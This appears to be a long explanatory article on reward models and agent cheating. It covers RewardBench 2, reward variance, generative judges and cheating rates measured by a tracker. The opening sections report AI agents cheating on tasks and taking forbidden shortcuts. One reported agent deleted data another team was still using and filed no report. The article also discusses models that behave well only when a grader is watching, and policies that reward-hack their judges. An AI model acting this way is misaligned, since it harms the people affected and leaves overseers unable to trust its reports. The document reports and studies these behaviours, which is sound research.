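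The reinforcement-learning experiments used simple monitors and models of 135 million to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show whether the method works on the models that cheat most inventively. In a separate experiment, Qwen3-32B, a larger open model, did not learn to cheat when fine-tuned on examples of a stronger model's work that included cheating. This is encouraging for developers who train on another model's output, but the experiment tested imitation, not reinforcement learning.

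### How often the newest models cheat

Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often 20 models cheat while acting as agents on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and filed no report. InternetUA lists Gray Swan's results for the Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash.

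| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic rarely cheat on this test. Both Gemini 4 models also cheat much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, from the previous generation, although differences in size or purpose may explain some of the difference. The Decoder reports that five OpenAI and Anthropic models tried to cheat in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs when AISI tested them earlier in 2026. That also suggests improvement, but AISI used hacking exercises, where models may be more likely to take a forbidden shortcut than in everyday work.

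Cheating rates depend heavily on the test. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and found cheating in 37.1% of the successful attempts. Excluding those attempts lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The strictest warnings against cheating cut it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but increased it in four models.

Gray Swan keeps its test items private, so developers can't train on them. A model may still recognise that it is in a test, and a reward-seeker that expects graders to penalise cheating would score as well as a model that ignores the grader. The low cheating rates still benefit users, because agents that don't cheat do less damage, whatever their reasons. Researchers would need something like the grader gap to find out whether the newest models would behave the same way without a grader, but Højmark and colleagues measured it only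 for o3's checkpoints, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5.

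## RewardBench 2 and what a benchmark score predicts

Developers can compare well over a hundred reward models on public benchmarks. In *PoEM*, for example, Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026) trained policies against four reward models that ranked high on RewardBench, the most widely used of these benchmarks. Choosing by rank makes sense only if the scores predict how useful a reward model will be. RewardBench's successor, RewardBench 2, was released with an unusually thorough test of whether they do.

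### The first RewardBench and why it was replaced

Few people had tested reward models systematically before the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released *RewardBench* in 2024. Each item in the benchmark has a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and the prompts cover chat, reasoning and safety. According to the accompanying paper, the answers in some items differ in a subtle but checkable way, such as a bug or a wrong fact. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the chosen answer higher, so guessing gives 50%.

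The best scores on the first RewardBench soon had little room to rise. Wizwand's *Reward modeling*, an undated list of benchmark results, reports 97.8% for one Skywork model. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. The first RewardBench reused prompts and answers from tests that developers also run on finished language models. Any correlation between reward-model scores and results on those tests may therefore be due to the shared prompts.

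Some developers may also have tuned their models to the old benchmark. Malik and colleagues trained 120 reward models, whose scores on the old and new benchmarks matched closely. The scores of other developers' models matched less closely, as one would expect if some developers had raised their old scores in ways that didn't carry over to the new benchmark. This is only weak evidence, because other developers' models also differ from one another in more ways than the 120 do.

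Leading reward models score 20 points or more lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. Much of that drop could come from the new format, in which a reward model has to pick the one right answer out of four. A model that picks the right answer in 90% of two-way comparisons would score it above all three wrong answers 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

### How the new benchmark works

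RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts in six domains. About 70% are previously unreleased questions that people asked chatbots, and Malik and colleagues found no overlap between the prompts and 20 widely used tests of language models. The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores.

| Domain | Prompts | Right answer | Wrong answers | Who or what checked them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
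| Factuality | 475 | Accurate | Contain errors | Two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys an added constraint | Break the constraint | A program, then people |
| Mathematics | 183 | Correct | Incorrect | A majority vote, then people |
| Safety | 450 | Declines, at least in part | Comply | GPT-4o with rubrics, then people |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the question | Answer a slightly different one | People, for the method only |
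| Ties | 102 | Any of several | Incorrect | People |

One prompt in the precise instruction following domain asks for the root meaning of "politics" with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The same language model wrote all four answers to each prompt in this domain. If different models wrote them, a reward model might have to choose between a poor answer that obeys the constraint and an excellent one that ignores it, and it isn't obvious which should score higher.

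A language model slightly rewrote each prompt in the focus domain, and other models answered the new version to produce the wrong answers. For example, one user asked about the reasons for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and the wrong answers discuss the bomb's environmental effects or its influence on international relations. Malik and colleagues checked that this method worked but did not check every item.

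In each item in the safety domain, one answer refuses the request and three comply. In one item, a user asks for a guide to building a tattoo gun at home, and the correct answer is a refusal. A reward model that favoured refusals regardless of the request would do very well on this domain, so a high score there doesn't show that a reward model will prefer a helpful answer to a refusal when the model should help.

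### The Ties score

The Ties domain covers prompts with several equally good answers, whereas most benchmarks treat one answer to each prompt as the best. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers, and there is no good reason to score red above green. The domain tests whether a reward model gives the right answers roughly equal scores while still scoring all of them above wrong ones.

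The score combines two checks: whether every right answer scores higher than every wrong one, and whether the gap between right and wrong answers is bigger than the spread among the right ones. Suppose a reward model gives the right answers red, green and violet 3.0, 2.6 and 2.4, and the wrong answer brown 1.0. It passes both checks, because the lowest right answer is 1.4 points above brown and the right answers are only 0.6 apart. If it gave red 5.0, green 2.6, violet 1.4 and brown 1.0, it would still pass the first check but fail the second, because the right answers would be 3.6 points apart and violet only 0.4 above brown.

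The wider spread wouldn't matter for best-of-N, but in reinforcement learning the second reward model would reward the policy far more for saying "red" instead of "violet" than for saying "violet" instead of "brown". The policy would lose variety and gain little correctness. The Ties score is one of the few reward-model benchmark measures that depend on the size of the scores as well as their order.

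### Labels that come from judges

The Factuality subset has the least certain labels. Some of its wrong answers contain errors that models made unprompted, and others contain subtle errors that models were told to include. GPT-4o labelled each answer as accurate or inaccurate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of the four answers for each item, and RewardBench 2 discarded the roughly 30% of items where the two models disagreed. People only spot-checked the rest.

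Claude 3.7 Sonnet had therefore picked the right answer in every item that remained. But it scored only 73.3% on factuality when Malik and colleagues later tested it as a judge on the finished benchmark. The test used different prompts, which asked for the best answer or for a rating out of ten, and an accurate answer isn't always the best one. Even so, verdicts that change this much with the wording of the prompt are a weak basis for labels.

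Requiring two judges to agree doesn't remove mistakes that both make, and it filters out many of the questions where accuracy is hardest to assess. The labels can't be very bad, though, because factuality was the best predictor of results in practice among the six domains.

### Choosing among 16 answers

Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16 selection, in which each reward model picked one of 16 answers to each question. The questions came from seven tests, including GSM8K, MATH, a coding test and a test of general knowledge. The answers came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an Ai2 model built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and fine-tuned on examples of good answers.

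Reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. Scores on the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and coding especially well. Scores on Focus and Ties were weaker predictors, probably because none of the seven tests directly uses the skills they measure.

This result depends on the model that writes the answers. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models, but so many of their 16 answers were right that choosing among them hardly mattered. *Skill-RM* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, with ten answers by a 72-billion-parameter model to each GSM8K question. An ordinary prompted judge scored 97.7% and a perfect selector would have scored 97.9%, so a reward model with a better benchmark score could do at most 0.2 percentage points better than this judge.

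### Seventeen training runs

In the second experiment, Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models as training targets for PPO. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT and used prompts from the Tulu mix, Ai2's preference data. They tested each trained policy on nine benchmarks. The starting model averaged 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3.

The ranges in the table show how each group of reward models did. The last two columns use different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.

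| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO | Best-of-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, training data included the Tulu mix | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |
| Built on Tulu, trained only on Skywork's data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |

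In the first group, the benchmark score had almost no relation to how good the trained policy was. The reward model that scored 49.8 produced a slightly better policy than the one that scored 68.5, and the best policy came from one that scored 55.5. The score did identify reward models bad enough to do harm. Training with the worst of the deliberately spoiled ones lowered the policy's performance to 38.0, far below where it started.

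The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own chat version of the model, had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at choosing among Tulu's answers, but training Tulu with them barely improved it. Weakening the KL penalty didn't solve this problem.

The cleanest comparison is between reward models trained with the same data, learning rate and number of passes through the data. Two built on Tulu scored about 59 and 60 on RewardBench 2, and the policies trained with them scored 60.3 and 59.5. One built on Llama Instruct scored 69.5 on RewardBench 2, but the policy trained with it scored 56.4.

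Across all 17 models, the correlation between benchmark score and result, calculated from the published figures, is 0.91 for selection and 0.72 for training. Without the three spoiled models, it falls to 0.65 for selection. For training it falls to −0.72, because the highest-scoring reward models were the mismatched ones.

### Why the model family matters

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. The mismatch they tested was fairly mild, since Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training. The team left out reward models from other families, such as Alibaba's Qwen, because their different tokenizers make PPO harder to set up. It is unknown how much worse a bigger mismatch would be.

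One possible cause is that reward models favour answers from their own model family. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues had reward models rank answers by eight language models to 977 prompts. Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's answers higher than other reward models did, and those built on Llama and Qwen showed the same tendency. All the reward models ranked the same answers, so differences in answer quality can't explain this. The preference was slight, but PPO with a Llama-based reward model could amplify it by pushing a Tulu policy towards Llama's style. The team didn't test that explanation.

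The starting model affects a reward model's values and skills as well as its style. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines ten open reward models built on Llama and Google's Gemma, and attributes biases in the values they favour to those starting models. In Malik and colleagues' experiments, a reward model built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model beat one built on a 70-billion-parameter Llama on the mathematics domain, by 71.6% to 69.9%.

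The drop for the two reward models trained only on Skywork's data is harder to interpret. Malik and colleagues attribute it to a mismatch between the reward models' training prompts and the prompts used in PPO. But Skywork's data also has different answers and labels, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

### What the score is valid for

A benchmark score is valid for a purpose if a higher score reliably means better results for that purpose. By this standard, RewardBench 2 is valid for choosing a reward model to rank answers, at least when the answers vary in quality. For training, it can rule out a very bad reward model, but it says little about which of several decent ones to use. (Accuracy also leaves out properties of the scores that affect how fast a policy learns.)

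Lambert, one of the benchmark's creators, similarly recommended in VentureBeat's *Your AI models are failing in production* using the scores to choose reward models for best-of-N sampling and data filtering. For PPO, Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply the recipe behind a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of downloading the top scorer.

Seventeen runs with one policy are a small basis for a general rule, and later results are mixed. In *Diffusion Reward Models*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) trained the same Tulu model against three reward models with RewardBench 2 scores of 62.9, 65.6 and 66.5. The resulting policies scored 73.6, 74.8 and 71.5 respectively on MT-Bench, so the highest-scoring reward model produced the lowest-scoring policy. All three policies scored far above the starting model's 59.4, even though the reward models came from the Llama 3 family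 rather than Tulu. A mismatch between the reward model and the policy may do less harm on a test of conversation than on the nine skill tests that Malik and colleagues used.

*Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as expected, the version of its system with the higher RewardBench 2 score also trained the better policy. The system, OpenRS, has an unmodified language model write criteria for judging answers. The version that scores answers separately gets 86.1 on RewardBench 2, and the version that compares them in pairs gets 90.7. The same policy averaged 69.4 over five tests when trained with the first version and 71.3 when trained with the second. Both versions use the same underlying judge, so model family can't explain the difference, but the comparison has only two data points.

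### The comparison with Preference Proxy Evaluations

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark from 2024, was designed to predict training results. The PPE study trained policies with different reward models, had people vote on the policies' answers, and looked for the benchmark measures that best predicted the votes. It found that a reward model's worst scores across domains predicted the votes better than its average scores. This makes sense because a policy can exploit one weak area of the reward model during training, however good the rest is.

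One part of PPE uses votes from Arena's website, and the other uses right and wrong answers to five existing tests, including MATH. Malik and colleagues object that developers also use those tests to grade finished models, a problem they also saw in the first RewardBench. The votes avoid this problem, but they reflect people's differing tastes and contain mistakes. Jia and colleagues marked what they considered obvious label errors in PPE's Chinese votes after consulting several language models and human reviewers. Such corrections may be right, but they can also favour judges that resemble the models consulted.

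Neither part of PPE would have warned developers about the mismatched reward models. Across the 14 of Malik and colleagues' reward models that weren't deliberately spoiled, PPE score and training result had a correlation of −0.72 for the part with right and wrong answers and −0.29 for the votes. Looking at the worst domain wouldn't have helped either. On RewardBench 2, the weakest domain for both kinds of reward model was precise instruction following, where the best Llama-based one scored 44% and the best one built on Tulu 3 8B SFT scored 39%. The problem the PPE paper found with averaging over domains seems separate from the one Malik and colleagues found with ignoring the policy.

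### Scores at the end of 2026

OpenRS, using a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model, has the highest published score of any named system in these papers, at 90.7. Wizwand lists an unnamed system at 92.1. The table gives some other results.

| System | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|
| OpenRS, Qwen3 235B as judge | 90.7 |
| Skill-RM, Qwen3.5 27B as judge | 85.0 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B | 84.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B, ordinary prompt | 81.1 |
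| OpenRS, Qwen3 8B as judge | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 64.9 |

Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench 2*, a database entry covering 188 models, lists the benchmark as not yet saturated. The benchmark still separates strong reward models from mediocre ones, but small differences near the top mean little. Because some domains have few prompts, chance alone gives a score in the mid-80s a margin of error of about two points.

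The separation also comes from only some of the domains. Skywork's model gets 98.4% on focus and 96.7% on safety, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher, but it gets 66.3% on precise instruction following. The average can hide accuracy close to guessing in this domain. OpenRS with the 8-billion-parameter judge gets 92.9% on mathematics but 26.9% on precise instruction following, where guessing gives 25%.

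A good result in one domain may not carry over even to a similar test. Skywork scored 66.3% on precise instruction following, the best in Malik and colleagues' list of leading models. But on IF-RewardBench, which also tests how well models judge whether answers follow instructions, Chen and colleagues list a rank correlation of only 0.133 between Skywork's ordering and the correct one. That corresponds to putting about 57% of pairs in the right order, compared with 76% for Skill-RM.

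The prompts in RewardBench 2 were new when it came out, but they are now public, and developers have begun to use them to build methods. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) uses 100 items from each of five domains to develop its instructions for judges and tests on the remainder. This leaves only 60 test prompts for precise instruction following, and a method developed on the benchmark's style of question still has an advantage over one that wasn't. Some papers also change the task. *RM-OPD* (2026) uses only the mathematics and safety domains and splits each choice among four answers into three pairs, which raises the expected score for guessing from 25% to 50%. Two papers can therefore both report a RewardBench 2 score of 80% for reward models of quite different quality.

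## Why a more accurate reward model can train a worse language model

Malik and colleagues found that some of the reward models with the highest RewardBench 2 scores trained poor policies, which they attributed to a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. The accuracy metric may also be a cause, because it counts how many pairs of answers a reward model orders correctly without measuring how far apart the scores are or how harmful each mistake is.

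### Order and spread

Suppose a policy gives three answers to a prompt, each a third of the time, and their true qualities are 0, 0.5 and 1. Two reward models score them:

| Reward model | Worst answer | Middle answer | Best answer | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 3 of 3 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.0 | 2 of 3 |

A's scores average 0.51, and B's average 0.367. Their variances are

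$$\mathrm{Var}_A = \frac{0.01^2 + 0^2 + 0.01^2}{3} \approx 0.00007, \qquad \mathrm{Var}_B = \frac{0.267^2 + 0.367^2 + 0.633^2}{3} \approx 0.20$$

B's variance is about 3,000 times A's. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls this quantity reward variance. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two answers drawn from the policy, so it measures how far apart the reward model scores the policy's own answers.

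The effect on learning is easiest to see in a policy with one adjustable number per answer, where a higher number makes the answer more likely. Basic reinforcement learning changes each number at a rate equal to the answer's probability times how far its score is above the average. B therefore raises the best answer's number 63 times as fast as A. B also mistakenly lowers the middle answer's number more than the worst answer's, but the policy's average true quality still initially rises 45 times as fast as with A.

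Razin and colleagues prove a general version for language models. They show that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount has a lower bound inversely proportional to the cube root of the reward variance. Other things being equal, this bound is about 14 times as high for A as for B. They also prove that a perfectly accurate reward model can make training arbitrarily slow, while one that ranks almost every pair of answers in the wrong order can make training fast if it scores a single excellent answer far above all the others. These proofs assume exact gradients, which real training can only estimate from samples. The comparison between fast and slow reward models also assumes that the language model has one adjustable number per answer.

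None of this affects best-of-N selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal there. This may partly explain why RewardBench 2 results predicted best-of-N performance much better than performance after training.

### Whether GRPO's rescaling solves the problem

Multiplying A's scores by 55 would give them the same variance as B's without making A more informative. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model uses most of its range to separate answers the policy rarely writes.

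GRPO rescales the scores again within each group of answers to a prompt. In the example, A's scores become −1.22, 0 and 1.22, and B's become −0.59, −0.82 and 1.41. The policy's true quality now initially rises 22% faster with A than with B. If a reward model's only problem is that its scores are close together, GRPO removes that problem, and accuracy then determines which reward model trains the policy better.

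The argument still partly holds, because GRPO also magnifies small errors in the scores. If each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, A would put the worst answer above the best about 24% of the time, while B would almost never do so. Some other algorithms don't rescale by group. Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory also held in experiments with GRPO, but their theorems don't cover the rescaled version.

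### Training with a perfectly accurate reward model

For their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold standard. They trained five proxy reward models on its labels, each with a different mix of answers from the policy itself and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They also made a flattened copy of the gold reward that ranked every pair correctly but gave the answers nearly equal scores.

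| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all training answers from the policy | 0.63 | 66% | 63% |
| Proxy, half from the policy | 0.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Proxy, none from the policy | 0.31 | 59% | 76% |
| Gold reward | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |
| Flattened gold reward | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |

They then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy against each one with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each answer's score with the average of the others sampled for the same prompt. The flattened reward raised the gold score much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one proxy raised the gold score faster than training on the gold reward itself. After one pass, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.51 with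 accuracy on UltraFeedback's answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94.

The negative correlation is partly due to the experiment's design, since the flattened reward is an artificial case of high accuracy and low variance. Among the five proxies, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers fell together, so comparing the proxies can't show which of the two mattered. The gold reward is better evidence because it wasn't flattened.

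The proxies' advantage was temporary. With longer training, the gold score levelled off sooner under a proxy and sometimes fell. Policies trained with more accurate reward models also reached a given gold score with less KL divergence from the starting policy. High variance therefore helps most in short training runs, which are common in RLHF partly because developers want to stop before reward hacking begins.

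### Errors that help and errors that harm

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) examines which reward model errors affect training. Some are harmless. An answer that scores below the policy's current average generally becomes less likely, so it makes little difference whether the reward model scores it slightly or far below that average. Errors on answers that the policy almost never writes also have little effect.

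A mistake can even help if it lowers the reward of a mediocre answer that would otherwise hold the policy back. Suppose the best answer to a prompt has a reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, while a mediocre answer has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 30%. Many bad answers, each very unlikely, share the remaining 69% and have a reward of −1. The policy's average reward is −0.44. The best answer exceeds that average by 1.44 and the mediocre one by 1.24, but the mediocre answer is 30 times as likely, so its logit, the number the policy converts into a probability, rises about 26 times as fast. The best answer therefore loses probability at first, even though it has the highest reward. Once the policy gives the mediocre answer nearly every time, it learns little because it rarely samples anything better.

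If the reward model wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, the best answer would be the only one above average, and training would move the policy straight towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved by such an error can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough. In a test with the same three rewards, the policy stalled on the mediocre answer when that answer was scored correctly and avoided it when it was scored as bad. The result depends on how similar the two answers are, because learning the mediocre one can help the policy learn the best one if they have a lot in common.

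This example also shows a limit of the variance result. The reward variance at the start is 0.70 with correct scores and only 0.04 with the helpful error, yet the policy reaches the best answer sooner with the error. With correct scores, the variance collapses later, when the policy settles on the mediocre answer. Someone who measured variance only at the start of training would therefore choose the slower reward.

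The same problem can affect rewards from fixed checks. Shang and colleagues used GRPO to train a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to follow two constraints at once, such as starting the response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier for the model at first, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easy one. When the model got a point only for satisfying both, it learned both in about half of the runs. In the others it learned neither, probably because it produced too few fully correct answers to learn from. Partial credit worked well when the two constraints were about equally hard at the start.

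### Accuracy on which prompts

Shang and colleagues used this theory to build harm-aware accuracy, which counts a mistake only if a rejected answer scores above both the preferred answer and the policy's average. They tested it by training four small language models against each of 13 public reward models, again with ArmoRM as the gold standard. The new measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings.

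The rank correlation between ordinary accuracy and the gain in gold score depended heavily on the choice of prompts. The table shows this correlation for three of the policies, calculated from the published results. One column uses accuracy on the training prompts, and the other uses accuracy on RewardBench 2, excluding its Ties domain. ArmoRM supplied the correct labels for both.

| Policy | Accuracy on training prompts | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 |
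|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | −0.11 | −0.40 |
| OLMo 2 1B SFT | −0.21 | −0.89 |

With so few reward models (13), only the −0.89 correlation is clearly different from zero. It means RewardBench 2 ranked the reward models almost in reverse order of usefulness for OLMo, Ai2's small open model. The two reward models least accurate on the benchmark, at 39% and 47%, trained the two best OLMo policies, and the most accurate, at 74%, trained the worst. But every reward model improved OLMo, and the largest gain was only about a third bigger than the smallest.

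InternLM2 1.8B was the best reward model for OLMo, but when Shang and colleagues used it to train the smallest Llama model, the gold score fell by 1.9 points. All the other reward models raised it by 0.3 to 0.5. No single accuracy figure could have predicted both results. Razin and colleagues had already proved that one reward model can be better than another for one starting policy and worse for a different one, because reward variance depends on the answers each policy gives.

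### Training judges to compare stories

The experiments so far used reward models that return a number. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) tested whether generative reward models train better policies when they reason before giving a verdict. The test used creative writing, where no program can check the answers.

They began with 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, each pair written for the same prompt, and treated the story with more votes as the better one. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict these preferences. This model, the gold judge, agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then used it to label about 21,800 more pairs and trained smaller Qwen3 judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on those labels.

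Each size came in two versions. The direct judge learned by supervised fine-tuning to answer A or B immediately. The reasoning judge wrote out its thoughts first and learned through GRPO, which rewarded it for reaching the right verdict, whatever the reasoning. For the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues compared several training methods by how often the judge agreed with the gold judge:

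| Training of the 4B reasoning judge | Agreement with the gold judge |
|---|---|
| None | 60.0% |
| STaR, which fine-tunes a model on its own successful reasoning | 60.7% |
| Imitating the reasoning of a 32B model | 64.7% |
| GRPO | 83.2% |

The GRPO recipe also included a bonus for judging a pair correctly in both orders. The bonus doubled every correct answer's reward within a group, so GRPO's rescaling cancelled it, as it did the difference in scale between A and B in the earlier example. Raychev and colleagues therefore attribute none of the improvement to the bonus.

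The judges' verdicts were then used to train policies with online DPO. At each step, the current policy wrote two stories for a prompt, so the pairs changed as the policy did. A judge compared the stories in both orders, and the pair was dropped if the two verdicts conflicted.

### Direct verdicts trained better-rated policies

At every size, the reasoning judge agreed with the gold judge on fixed pairs of stories more often than the direct judge did. But the policies trained by the direct judge mostly got higher Elo ratings, which Raychev and colleagues calculated by having the gold judge compare stories from saved versions of all the policies. The table shows how far the best version trained by the direct judge was ahead of the best version trained by the reasoning judge, and how often the gold judge would be expected to prefer its stories.

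| Policy size | Judge size | Elo lead of the direct judge's policy | 95% interval | Expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 | 45% |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 | 66% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 | 56% |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 | 70% |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 | 69% |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 | 56% |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 | 82% |
| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 | 85% |

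The direct judge's policy was ahead in seven of the eight settings, and in five of them the interval excluded zero. The intervals cover only randomness in the comparisons, and each setting had one training run per judge, so some gaps could change if the runs were repeated.

The policies trained with reasoning judges also lost more of their gains, falling by an average of 130 Elo from their best point to the end of training, compared with 60 for those trained with direct judges. One run with a reasoning judge showed the usual pattern of over-optimisation, as the policy's rating from its own judge kept rising over the last 140 steps while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501.

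More training made a reasoning judge more accurate but not always better at training a policy. A judge saved after 250 steps of GRPO agreed with the gold judge 79.2% of the time, and one saved after 300 steps agreed 82.3% of the time, yet the 250-step judge trained the better-rated policy.

Bigger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best direct judge was the largest, with 14 billion parameters. Among reasoning judges, the 8-billion-parameter one did slightly better than the 14-billion one. With direct judges, the policy's rating rose on average by about 136 Elo for each doubling of the judge's size and about 176 for each doubling of the policy's size. With reasoning judges, the figures were 116 and 119. These averages come from only 16 combinations of judge and policy, and Raychev and colleagues don't offer them as predictions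 for larger models.

### How much depends on the gold judge

The experiment trained the direct judges with supervised fine-tuning and the reasoning judges with GRPO, so the difference in training, rather than reasoning, could have caused the gap.

The gold judge is also a direct judge from the same model family. Raychev and colleagues suggest that when policies begin writing stories unlike those on Reddit, fine-tuned judges may fall back on the preferences of the models they were built from. The gold judge and the smaller direct judges might then share preferences that the reasoning judges lack, and policies trained with the direct judges would get higher ratings without being better. Nobody has tested this. High gold ratings can hide problems, since 94% of the stories from one highly rated direct-judge policy began with the same line.

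As a check, a second judge, a different and much larger Qwen model, compared stories from the best versions of the policies in two of the settings. It preferred the direct judge's policy in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive about which policy is better overall. The results in each setting do suggest that the gold ratings overstate the gap. With 4-billion-parameter judges, the second judge preferred the direct judge's policy in 17 of 40 comparisons (43%), while the gold ratings imply 69%. With 14-billion-parameter judges, it did so in 25 of 40 (63%), while the gold ratings imply 82%. Both implied rates lie outside the 95% intervals for the second judge's results. No people rated the stories.

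### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a sharper contrast between Qwen3-14B, a general model, and RRM-32B, a model trained specifically to judge. Both judges write out their reasoning, and their scores on three benchmarks were within 0.6 points of each other, including 87.9% and 88.5% on a version of RewardBench 2 split into pairs. They used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and conversation, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

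Low reward variance can't be the main explanation, because it would have made the reward rise slowly, and the reward from RRM-32B didn't. The policy was learning to get higher scores from RRM-32B in ways that didn't improve its answers.

Lai and colleagues attribute this to "spurious correctness", in which a judge reaches the right verdict for the wrong reason. In their example, a user is upset about a presentation that went terribly, and the judge compares a sympathetic answer with a cold, clinical one. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer but gives its bulleted list as the reason. A policy trained with this judge might learn to write lists instead of showing sympathy.

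To measure this, they had Gemini 3 Pro write a reference explanation for each benchmark pair and check whether the judge's explanation identified the same deciding factor. On HelpSteer3, a set of pairs with human-written comments, 40% of Qwen3-14B's correct verdicts had reasons that didn't match the reference, compared with 59% of RRM-32B's. The gaps were similar on the other two benchmarks.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that language models almost never reach a correct answer to a mathematics problem through invalid reasoning, but often pick the better of two answers while giving a flawed critique. A comparison has only two possible verdicts, so a judge that guesses will be right half the time. If a judge finds the real reason in half of all pairs and guesses on the rest, it gets 75% right, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses.

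When its reasoning didn't match the reference on HelpSteer3, RRM-32B still gave the right verdict about 64% of the time, which is better than guessing. The figure for Qwen3-14B was 53%. Both figures assume that no wrong verdict came with a matching reason. RRM-32B may have relied on features such as formatting, which often go along with quality and which a policy can easily exaggerate. Some of its reasons may also have been valid but different from Gemini's.

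### Rewarding the reasoning as well

Rewarding only correct verdicts, the usual way to train a generative judge, can make the judge's reasoning worse. When Lai and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B this way, its accuracy on HelpSteer3 rose from 74.1% to 75.5%, but the share of its correct verdicts with mismatched reasons also rose, from 40% to 47%.

Their method, R-Align, rewards the judge only if its verdict is right and its explanation matches the reference. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, checks whether the explanations match during training because using Gemini would cost too much. R-Align lowered the share of mismatched explanations to 29% and raised accuracy to 76.3%. The table shows the average score across eight tests for policies trained with each judge. The starting policy scored 53.9.

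| Judge | Untrained | Trained on verdicts only | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 58.1 | 57.6 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | 59.1 | 59.4 | 61.7 |

### Does bad reasoning cause the gap?

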